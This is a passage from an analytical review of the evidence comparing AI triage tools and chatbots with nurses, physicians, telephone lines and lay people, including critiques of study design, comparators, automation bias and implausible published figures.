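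Even if the figures were correct, the sample would not represent the department well. The 657 patients accounted for 0.9% of the 73,236 visits. Fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded the conversations when their shifts allowed it, which probably excluded the busiest periods and the sickest patients. Only four patients were at level 1. The nurses also made their triage decisions on the spot, while the physicians on the panel read full transcripts with no time limit.

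### What happened to the patients afterwards

Wong and Wong also checked the triage of 226 of their patients against what happened to them later. They counted 130 as high-risk, 13 because their illness became life-threatening and 117 because they were admitted to hospital or needed substantial treatment, such as intravenous fluids or drugs. A triager was counted as catching a high-risk patient if it put them in one of the top three categories.

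The AI system caught 124 of the 130 patients, and the nurses who had originally triaged them caught 117. Among the other 96 patients, the system raised 19 false alarms and the nurses raised 18. Because the false-alarm rates were almost equal, a greater tendency to flag patients cannot explain why the system caught more.

This is some of the better evidence for an AI system, but it rests on a net difference of seven patients at one hospital. Both the system and the nurses put all 13 patients with a life-threatening illness in the top two categories, so none of the seven had one. Many patients who need a drip or a hospital bed can safely wait. The system also worked from the nurse's note, which included the vital signs and the patient's condition on arrival. The result supports using the system to check a nurse's decision, but it is weaker evidence about how the system would perform without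 a nurse.

A much larger study at Mount Sinai in New York, *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), tested a different skill. Over two months in 2024, 574 triage nurses at six hospitals recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. The researchers compared their predictions for 46,912 visits with those of a model trained on earlier visits.

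| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients correctly predicted | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Other patients correctly predicted | 85.7% | 88.9% |

The top row overstates the skill of both the model and the nurses. Only 19.4% of the patients were admitted, so answering "no" every time would have been right 80.6% of the time, one percentage point less often than the nurses. The other two rows are better evidence. The model made fewer errors of both kinds, so its advantage does not depend on how one weighs them. Drawing a straight line between its published cutoffs suggests it would have identified about 75% of admissions at the nurses' false-alarm rate. This comparison still favors the model somewhat, because the nurses' result is an average over 574 nurses with different levels of caution.

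The model also had help from the nurses, whose ESI levels and triage notes were among its inputs, along with past diagnoses and the number of earlier visits. The nurses could see the patients but were unlikely to have time to study their histories.

Nover and colleagues then combined the nurse's prediction with the model's, and accuracy fell slightly, from 86.7% to 86.2%. (The model used a stricter cutoff here than in the table.) As they describe the rule, the combined prediction was admission only if the nurse and the model both predicted it. This was a weak test of whether the nurses had useful information that the model lacked, because a nurse who correctly expected an admission could not correct the model when it missed one.

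Even a perfect forecast of admissions would not rank patients by urgency, because some emergencies are resolved within hours without admission and some patients who need a bed can safely wait. In Mount Sinai's records since 2019, only 38.6% of level 2 patients were admitted. About half of all admitted patients had been triaged to level 3, because that level is so common.

The nurses treated urgency and admission as separate questions. They predicted admission for only 40.4% of the urgent patients at level 2. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* likewise describes the ESI as a tool for prioritizing care, not for predicting where the patient will go next. Admission also depends on how a hospital organizes its beds. At Mount Sinai, a stay in an observation unit did not count as an admission. Heerschap and colleagues decided against judging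 triage mainly by later outcomes, partly because local admission practices affect those outcomes.

The New York researchers built their model for planning. Mount Sinai presents it in *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* as a way to identify likely admissions sooner and relieve crowding. The study is reasonable evidence that such a model can forecast the need for beds, but it does not measure how often the nurses or the model misjudged urgency.

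### Clinicians scored against their colleagues

The 97.5% and 60.0% at the start of this section come from *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), which tested Sentinel, an AI agent that triages the readings patients take at home with blood pressure cuffs, scales and oxygen sensors. Sentinel uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel and employs the researchers, ran the test.

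Sentinel graded 500 readings from 340 patients, and three of six clinicians (physicians and nurse practitioners) also graded each reading. The four grades were emergency (the patient should be contacted within an hour), urgent (within a day), review within two weeks, and no action.

Two clinicians gave the same grade to a reading only 59.7% of the time. When the same reading came up again, clinicians matched their own earlier grade 75.8% of the time. With so much disagreement, Kim and colleagues used leave-one-out scoring, comparing each clinician with the two others who had graded the same reading and Sentinel with the same pairs. Adding up the results for the six clinicians gives this comparison:

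| | Sentinel | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the pair | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| Emergencies caught | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 24 of 40 (60.0%) |
| Emergency or urgent readings caught | 90.9% | 69.5% |
| Graded too urgent | 18.9% | 16.3% |

The 40 emergencies came from 24 distinct readings. All three clinicians had called eight of these emergencies, and two of the three had done so for the other 16. Leave-one-out scoring compares each clinician with the other two, and uses a reading only when those two agree. The eight unanimous readings therefore counted three times each, giving 24 successes, while the 16 split readings counted once each, as a miss by the clinician who had disagreed.

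The clinicians' 60.0% is the rate at which a third clinician agreed when two others judged a case to be an emergency. It is a fair benchmark for Sentinel, which agreed with such pairs much more often. It does not show that clinicians miss 40% of real emergencies, because nobody checked what happened to the patients, and some of the clinicians who disagreed may have been right.

One nurse practitioner accounted for seven of the 16 misses. The same person caught 20 of 21 readings that needed action within a day, so the misses seem to come from how this clinician separated readings that needed action within an hour from those that could wait up to 24. Without that person, the clinicians would have caught 23 of 32, or 72%.

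Sentinel also graded more readings as emergencies than the clinicians did. Among the 467 readings on which at least two clinicians agreed, it graded 56 as emergencies, while the clinicians' majority graded 24 that way. To check whether Sentinel had overstated the urgency, the company had two physicians review the 17 readings it had graded at least two levels more urgent than the majority had. They concluded that none was true overtriage. But they could read Sentinel's reasoning before deciding, and they still chose a less urgent grade than Sentinel's for six of the 17, which the company labeled "debatable". The physicians did not review the 38 readings that Sentinel had graded as less urgent than the majority had.

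Kim and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, applying fixed limits, such as a maximum blood pressure, to the same 467 readings. Of the 104 readings that the majority considered emergency or urgent, the fixed limits missed two and Sentinel missed 12. But the limits raised 148 false alarms, compared with 52 for Sentinel, or about ten extra false alarms for each miss avoided. A clinic that considered a missed reading more than ten times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the fixed limits, provided its staff could handle the extra work.

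The largest unfairness is that Sentinel used more information and time than the clinicians. It could search the patient's chart, made about ten lookups per reading, and took a median of 94.5 seconds. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries with charts of recent readings, diagnoses, hospital stays and notes. They could take as long as they liked, but their median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, and no patient's care depended on their answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap. Giving Sentinel only the summaries, or having the clinicians search the charts themselves, would show how much of its advantage came from better judgment and how much from seeing more of the record.

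## AI triage tools in working emergency departments

Researchers can also compare waiting times, deaths or admissions when a department's nurses use an AI tool and when they don't. This method doesn't require agreement on the right triage level for each patient. The two groups of patients must be similar enough that they would have fared about the same without the tool, and few studies achieve this.

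### Three departments before and after TriageGO

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) studies TriageGO, a tool introduced at three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works and estimates its value to the hospitals.

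The nurse enters the usual triage data, including vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. Software trained on local records then estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or enter intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. If either of the first two passes a set limit, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse can choose another level.

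TriageGO's rule for the lower levels differs from the ESI's, which counts resources. A healthy man of 25 who needs an X-ray and stitches for an injured finger uses two types of resource, which puts him at ESI level 3. He is very unlikely to be admitted, so TriageGO might recommend level 4 or 5. Some patients may move out of level 3 because the tool defines the levels differently, even if nobody's judgment has improved.

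| | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, which would explain how changing triage levels could shorten visits.

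The smaller share of patients at levels 1 and 2 could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies. Telling which requires knowing what share of critically ill patients nurses put at level 1 or 2 in each period.

### What else changed in those months

Many of the 7,840 extra visits may have occurred because emergency visits in the United States were recovering from their fall early in the pandemic. Levin and colleagues treat the increase as a benefit of the tool, because a department that treats patients faster has room for more. But shorter stays do not by themselves attract more patients. They could keep patients who would otherwise have left early, but the published counts imply that about 2.3% of patients left early before the change and 2.2% after it, a difference that accounts for almost none of the extra visits.

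If all 7,840 extra patients had belonged at level 4 or 5, the share at those levels would have risen from 23.9% to 30.4% without any change in how nurses triaged. The median stay would probably have fallen too, since minor problems take less time. The actual share reached 35.4%, so extra minor cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The seasons may also affect the results, because the 180 days before a launch and the 180 days after it fall in opposite halves of the year. The departments introduced the tool between May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023. For a department that started on either date, the comparison would be between a winter without the tool and a summer with it, and winter brings more flu and more seriously ill older patients. A launch also comes with training and attention from managers, which could improve triage even if the software had no effect.

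Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured. A better check would be to compare stays over the same months in departments without the tool. If stays there had fallen by 12 minutes, only about seven of the 19 minutes could be credited to TriageGO. Staggering the launches also helps, because a staffing change that affects every department at once will not coincide with all three launch dates. With only three departments, though, other changes could still coincide with the launches.

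The financial estimate depends on the same question. Levin and colleagues calculate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Most of the larger figure is revenue from the extra visits, so much of it disappears if those patients would have come anyway. Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who also led the Porto Alegre audit, are entitled to royalties from the technology. Both work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which funded the evaluation and owns the company that sells the tool.

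### The Istanbul study

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Over 23 days in the fall of 2024, nurses at a busy public hospital in Istanbul reportedly triaged 6,000 adults with each of three systems: the ESI, the Manchester system, and Infermedica, a commercial AI tool that uses questions about symptoms to produce a risk score.

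| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Patients with complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Patients classified as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average satisfaction out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The odds ratio for death in the department was 0.39 for Infermedica compared with Manchester, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.47.

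It is unclear how patients were assigned to a triage system. Boğa describes them as randomized but also calls the study observational. A computer reportedly picked 18,000 patients from all eligible visits and divided them evenly among the three systems. The study excluded anyone who visited more than once during the 23 days, which nobody could have known at a patient's first visit. This suggests that the selection happened afterwards, but a nurse has to know which system to use when the patient arrives. In June 2025, seven months after the last visit, the ethics committee approved an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. Standard care at this hospital was a three-color scale, which was not one of the systems compared.

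The risk groups also suggest that the comparison was unfair. Boğa defined them by vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis, in the same way for all three systems. If patients had been divided at random, it would be very unlikely for one group of 6,000 to have 20.0% in the worst category and another to have 9.9%. Either the Manchester patients were sicker on arrival, which would raise their death rate under any triage system, or the triage system influenced the risk classification.

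The number of deaths is also hard to believe. The width of the confidence interval gives a rough idea of how many there were, because

standard error of the log odds ratio ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the deaths in the two groups. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.10. Together with the odds ratio, that points to roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 380 in the Manchester group. About 6% of the Manchester patients would then have died in the department, even though the study had excluded people with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment. At Kaiser, only about 3% of adults had any event in the top two groups of critical care, which include death in the department.

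To have caused this difference, the tool would have had to save nearly four lives per 100 patients, mainly by getting them to a doctor 20 minutes sooner. That is not plausible for patients who were stable on arrival.

Other results look odd too. Every satisfaction score was between 8 and 10 for Infermedica, 7 and 9 for the ESI, and 6 and 8 for Manchester, and the standard deviations were almost exactly what they would be if the three scores in each range were equally common. The sample also had about as many people aged 76 to 85 as aged 26 to 35. The error rates come from 300 charts per system, with about three errors for Infermedica and eight for Manchester. The published table scales these counts up to 6,000 patients, which makes a difference that could be due to chance look highly significant. The odds ratio of 0.39 is not usable evidence that AI triage saves lives unless someone can explain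 these patterns from the raw records.

### A randomized trial at ambulance dispatch

Reviewers disagree on how many randomized trials of AI triage exist. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* includes six studies and describes them as observational, cross-sectional or system-development work. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* lists another review of seven studies, from largely the same countries, that counts five as randomized trials. That label is doubtful because the review assessed its studies with STROBE, a checklist for observational research.

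Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They found that AI models separated high-risk from low-risk adults well, but concluded that this does not establish better outcomes for patients. They also estimate that AI could avoid 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. They modelled these numbers using assumed rates, not data from departments that used such a tool.

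Better evidence comes from ambulance dispatch, a step before the emergency department. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomized trial at two Swedish dispatch centers. It covered 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one. On a randomly chosen set of these occasions, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient whom an AI model rated at highest risk. On the rest, the computer calculated the risk scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose which patient would get the ambulance.

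Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if that patient turned out to have the highest early warning score, or tied for it, after the patients' vital signs were measured. The ambulance crews did not know which dispatchers had seen the advice. The model had been trained to predict outcomes other than this score, so it was not simply being judged by its own definition of risk.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
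|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with advice | 68.3% |
| Always following the advice (estimated) | 72.2% |

The advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over random choice. It also seems to have made them faster, as the median time between comparing the patients and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96.

But the result is fragile. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can make the result nonsignificant. Of the 350 discarded attempts, 200 had started in the group without advice from the computer, so some dispatchers may have tried again when they got none. The trial shows that the advice can change who gets the first ambulance, but not that it helped patients recover better.

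### Following and overriding the advice

Dispatchers who saw the advice followed it 80.9% of the time, but those who could not see it chose the same patient 54.0% of the time. The advice therefore changed only about 27 decisions in every 100, for a net gain of about six correct ones.

Dispatchers overrode the advice on about 126 occasions. Had they followed it every time, they would have made about 26 more correct choices. Some overrides may still have been sensible, since an early warning score does not capture, for example, severe pain. But the model was right 78.5% of the time when it reported high confidence and 67.4% when it reported low confidence, and dispatchers were almost as likely to override it when its confidence was high. Spangler and colleagues also cite an earlier randomized trial of AI alerts for cardiac arrest, which found no effect. The trial's researchers blamed staff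 for not acting on the alerts.

More obedience would not always help. How well a nurse does with a tool depends on how often the tool is right and on how the nurse responds when it is wrong:

accuracy with the tool = q × R + (1 − q) × W

where q is how often the tool is right, R is the nurse's accuracy when it is right, and W is the nurse's accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose a nurse working alone chooses the correct level for 75% of patients, and that right advice raises this to 90%. The table compares a nurse who usually accepts wrong advice (W = 40%) with one who usually catches it (W = 70%):

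| How often the tool is right | Nurse who usually accepts wrong advice | Nurse who usually catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 85% | 88% |

The first nurse does worse with the 60% tool than with no tool. The second nurse does better with it than either does alone, because the two make different mistakes. A nurse can see gray skin that the software has no data on, while the software may pick up a risky combination of age, medical history and vital signs. Working together does not help if both miss the same heart attack because the patient has no chest pain. With the 90% tool, both nurses do worse than the tool alone because they sometimes reject good advice.

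Experiments suggest that people often act like the first nurse. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a simulation of remote monitoring in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten patients, with different kinds of AI help. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Notes pointing to the relevant data made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction. This is a reason to doubt that explanations like TriageGO's will protect nurses from bad recommendations, although most participants were students and none was treating a real patient.

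Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A triage tool that is accurate at first could lead staff to trust it too much in the same way.

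Clinicians' certainty might help show when they should override a tool. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses were less accurate than a scoring tool at predicting hospital admission overall, but more accurate when they felt confident. The study suggested using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they were certain.

Nurses in some departments already make these choices every day. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes nine emergency departments in Shanghai where nurses were using the same AI triage system by mid-2025. The study measured their intention to use the system, not how often they overrode it. Boğa notes that many health systems have not settled how clinicians, hospitals and developers should share liability when AI advice contributes to harm. That uncertainty could discourage nurses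 from choosing a less urgent level than the tool recommends, even when they are right.

A hospital that monitors an AI triage tool needs to know how often nurses follow its advice when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. An overall acceptance rate of 90% could mean that the tool is excellent or that nurses have stopped checking its advice.

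## Triage by telephone and by patients themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home might otherwise have called an advice line, searched the web or trusted their own judgment, but would rarely have seen an emergency nurse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes the service as a first point of contact with no clinician to catch its errors. Emergency nurses are therefore the wrong comparison for it. The alternatives at home also have error rates, which depend just as much on the cases researchers choose.

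### Nurses and doctors on the phone

A nurse on the phone cannot see the patient or take a pulse, and relies on what the caller thinks to mention. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, a Danish study, cites accuracy rates from 49% to 98% for telephone triage.

The choice of calls explains part of that range. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, cite a systematic review in which telephone triage outside office hours was safe for 97% of all callers, 89% of callers with urgent problems, and 46% of high-risk groups. *Development and testing of the KERNset*, a Dutch paper, similarly gives rates of potentially unsafe triage of about 10% for all contacts and 50% in studies with high-risk simulated patients.

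Simulated patients call with a scripted illness without telling the staff that the call is a test. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) used them at 17 Dutch centers and compared the staff's questions and advice with standards agreed in advance. The right answer to each call is therefore known, but a set of high-risk scripts does not resemble an ordinary evening's calls. If one call in 18 was high-risk, a service that mishandled 54% of high-risk calls and no others would still be safe for 97% of callers.

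Audits of recordings cover ordinary calls. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (2020), Graversen, Christensen and colleagues had 24 physicians assess 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish services. GPs answered the calls in one region, while nurses using decision-support software or physicians from various specialties answered them in the other, around Copenhagen.

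| | GPs | Nurses with software | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any undertriage | 17.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Clinically relevant undertriage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Any overtriage | 11% | 23% | 20% |
| Clinically relevant overtriage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

The "clinically relevant" rows leave out decisions that were only slightly too low or too high. In those rows, GPs and nurses made errors on nearly the same share of calls (11.6% and 12.8%), but the nurses' errors were mostly on the cautious side. The nurses also asked the essential questions more often, so caution may not be the only difference between the two groups.

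Only one physician assessed each call, and assessors tended to rate triage by their own professional group more favorably. The panel included no nurses, so triage by nurses did not benefit from this tendency. The assessors also judged the recording rather than the patient's later course, so they could not count an emergency that nothing in the call revealed.

Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, followed 1,833 adults who called two Dutch services about breathlessness in 2020 and 2021 through to a diagnosis. At these services, a triage nurse asks roughly five questions, software suggests an urgency level, and the nurse can overrule it. Of the callers, 305 had a life-threatening condition, such as heart failure or severe COVID-19. Staff assigned high urgency, meaning an ambulance or care within an hour, to 54% of these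 305 callers and to 35% of the others. They changed the software's suggestion for 30% of all callers, but these changes did not increase the number of emergencies caught.

These figures give an ability (log odds ratio) of about 0.8, compared with 2.27 for the Kaiser nurses. But the Dutch callers all had the same worrying complaint, so the sample lacked the easy cases that raise this score. The misses also varied in severity. Of the 140 callers with a missed emergency, 80% were due to see someone within three hours, and 13 got only telephone advice.

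### What happened to NHS 111 callers

NHS 111 is the urgent care phone line of England's National Health Service. Call handlers without clinical training work through a software script, and about half of the callers then go to a local service, where a clinician, usually a nurse, calls back and triages them again. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked 98,946 calls that went through both stages to hospital records for the next 24 hours. Their counts allow a comparison of the two stages, treating "needs care within two hours" as the alarm and hospital admission as the outcome:

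| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients flagged | 82% | 45% |
| Other callers flagged | 70% | 18% |
| Ability (log odds ratio) | 0.66 | 1.33 |

The call handlers look much safer in the top row because they flagged most of the people who called. The clinicians were better at telling the two groups apart. The comparison is somewhat biased in the clinicians' favor, because their advice influenced who went to hospital. It also leaves out the callers whom the handlers had sent straight to emergency care, who probably included many of the clearest emergencies. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, a study of 972,221 calls about children, also found that clinicians did better.

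The clinicians told 1,477 patients who were later admitted that they could wait more than six hours. These patients accounted for 1.5% of all calls but 18.6% of admitted patients. Most of them went home within a day, so some may not have been urgent. The odds of such a miss depended far more on the clinician than on the patient's age or sex. After adjustment for symptoms and other differences, they varied about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians. An AI system compared with the phone line as a whole could therefore be better than some of its clinicians and worse than others.

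*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* covers 3.6 million calls about adults from 2013 to 2017. Of the callers who were neither told to go to an emergency department nor sent an ambulance, 10.8% went to an emergency department anyway. Hospitals admitted 39.2% of those who went, compared with 38.2% of those who went after more urgent advice. By the paper's counts, about 42% of the patients admitted after going to an emergency department had received the less urgent advice. This is not an error rate, because the less urgent advice included seeing a GP within an hour, and that GP may have sent the patient to hospital.

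Evidence on deaths is more reassuring. Graversen and colleagues cite two large randomized trials that compared nurses with GPs on the phone and found no excess deaths or hospital admissions from nurse triage. The review *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* reaches a similar conclusion from mostly observational studies.

### How well people judge urgency by themselves

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of self-triage, in which people decide for themselves whether and where to seek care. Overall accuracy was 47% to 62% for lay people, 58% to 76% for LLMs, and anywhere from 11.5% to 90% for symptom checkers, which are apps and websites that ask about symptoms and recommend a next step. The averages by urgency are more informative:

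| Correct answer | Lay people | Symptom checkers | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 67.9% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Non-emergency care | 70.8% | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Self-care | 35.6% | 42.1% | 10.8% |

Lay people recognized emergencies about as often as the LLMs did. Both were much worse at recognizing when a patient could stay at home, and the LLMs were worse at this than lay people. The LLMs were mostly versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so their results are weak evidence about current systems, although ChatGPT Health also overtriaged most home-care cases. The three columns come from different studies, which usually used clear-cut invented cases, and 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect.

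A direct comparison avoids some of these problems. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults judged the same 45 vignettes that researchers had entered into 15 symptom checkers. The people were right 60.9% of the time and the checkers 58%. Most participants beat ten of the 15 checkers, but the checkers caught 80.6% of emergencies on average.

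That strength had faded by 2020, when *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* tested 22 checkers on the 45 vignettes. Median accuracy was 55.8%, close to the 59.1% of 2015, but the newer checkers were more dangerous for someone with an emergency such as a heart attack. They made 1.11 overtriage errors for every undertriage error, down from 2.82 in 2015, and missed more than 40% of emergencies.

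### The Oxford trial of people using chatbots

All these scores measure people and software separately. In practice, a person describes the problem to the software, reads the answer and decides what to do. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues tested that process in a randomized trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, published in Nature Medicine. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), doctors wrote the scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted.

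Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes a study that randomly assigned 1,298 participants in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used its usual resources. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* lists those resources as a web search, the person's own experience or the NHS website. Participants had to identify the likely condition in a scenario and choose a course of action, such as calling a GP or an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

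| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure.

Later papers usually quote the drop of 60 percentage points in the first column, which measures diagnosis. On triage, the drop was about 12 points, and the models alone chose the wrong action in 44% of cases. Even if participants had matched the models' accuracy, they would have done about as well as the unaided lay people in the review by Kopka and colleagues. The trial is therefore strong evidence that testing a model alone does not predict what its users will do, but communication explains only part of the triage errors. All three models are also several generations old.

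The Oxford researchers traced the loss to three problems. Participants often did not know what to tell the model, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that participants could not tell apart. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in diagnostic accuracy largely to incomplete or wrong information from users. The trial's published evidence for that is limited, because the Oxford researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, too few to show how much each problem contributed.

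*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first part of the problem the "preformulation gap". By the time a case becomes a vignette, someone has already turned the patient's story into a medical description. Clinicians normally do this by asking questions, and a chatbot can try to do the same. Breda and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of an AI agent. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information, mostly by asking follow-up questions. Diagnostic accuracy was on average 27.6% higher with those four. This suggests that chatbots can recover some of the missing information, but the study did not measure whether users chose the right level of care.

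The agent's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of physicians who read the same conversations. The physicians could not ask their own questions, so the result does not show that the agent would be more accurate than a physician talking to the patient.

A chatbot may have all the facts and still leave its user unsure what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that answered a vague question about dizziness with self-care advice, a conditional warning to seek urgent care and a request for more information.

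In another trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Germany judge the urgency of a real case from the patient's description, read advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and then judge the urgency again. Participants read finished advice instead of chatting with the tool, so they could not leave out information it needed.

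| Correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada helped mainly by leading people to decide they could stay at home, while ChatGPT made them more likely to see a doctor unnecessarily. Both seem to have helped with emergencies, but the percentages correspond to only 22 people in each group. The increases, from 14 to 18 for Ada and from 15 to 20 for ChatGPT, were not statistically significant. ChatGPT received the full description but did not improve decisions overall, so getting patients to say more would not have been enough.

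### Matching the comparator to the use

The comparator should be whatever the AI system would replace, and the measure should be the decision that reaches the patient:

| Use of the AI system | Comparator | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an advice line by itself | The staff who answer now, at the same stage of the call | Advice on the same calls, and what happened to the callers |
| Advises a nurse during the call | Nurses with their current software | The nurse's final decision |
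| Advises people at home | Similar people using web searches and their own judgment | What people decide to do |

Few studies of patient-facing tools come close to this. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of rule-based tools. The studies used four different standards: a nurse's assessment at a clinic, a physician's triage, a nurse's telephone triage and the care patients used over the next 48 hours. *Patients’ self-triage for unscheduled urgent care* matched methods more carefully, testing a Belgian self-triage platform on simulated scenarios and comparing it with phone services that researchers had tested in a similar way. The platform's sensitivity for emergencies was 97% and its undertriage rate was 1.9%, but its specificity was 69%.

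Even with the right kind of comparator, the result depends on which published rate is used. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* describes its app's 10% undertriage as similar to published rates for telephone triage, including 17.7% for the Danish GPs. It also quotes the GPs' rate of clinically relevant undertriage, which was 7.3%. The nurses in that audit had rates of 10.3% for any undertriage and 3.7% for clinically relevant undertriage. The app's 10% covers undertriage of any kind, so on the same measure its rate is much lower than the GPs' and about the same as the nurses'. Comparing it with the nurses' 3.7% would make the app look nearly three times as dangerous, but only because the lower figure leaves out undertriage that wasn't clinically relevant.

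Without a chatbot, some of its users would call an advice line and others would rely on their own judgment. Suppose that 75% of a chatbot's users who have an emergency seek care in time, compared with 80% of people who call the local advice line and 70% of those who rely on their own judgment. If 30 of every 100 chatbot users with an emergency would otherwise have called the line, 73 would have sought care in time without the chatbot (0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 70), so two more do so with it. If 70 would have called, 77 would have sought care in time without the chatbot, so two fewer do so with it. Comparing the chatbot only with the advice line would make it look harmful in both cases, and comparing it only with unaided judgment would make it look helpful in both.

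## Which patients the errors fall on

Suppose that two triagers each miss ten of every 100 emergencies. One misses men and women about equally often, while the other's ten misses are all women whose heart attacks caused no chest pain. The second triager is far more dangerous for women with such heart attacks, but a comparison of overall error rates would not show this.

### Disparities in human triage

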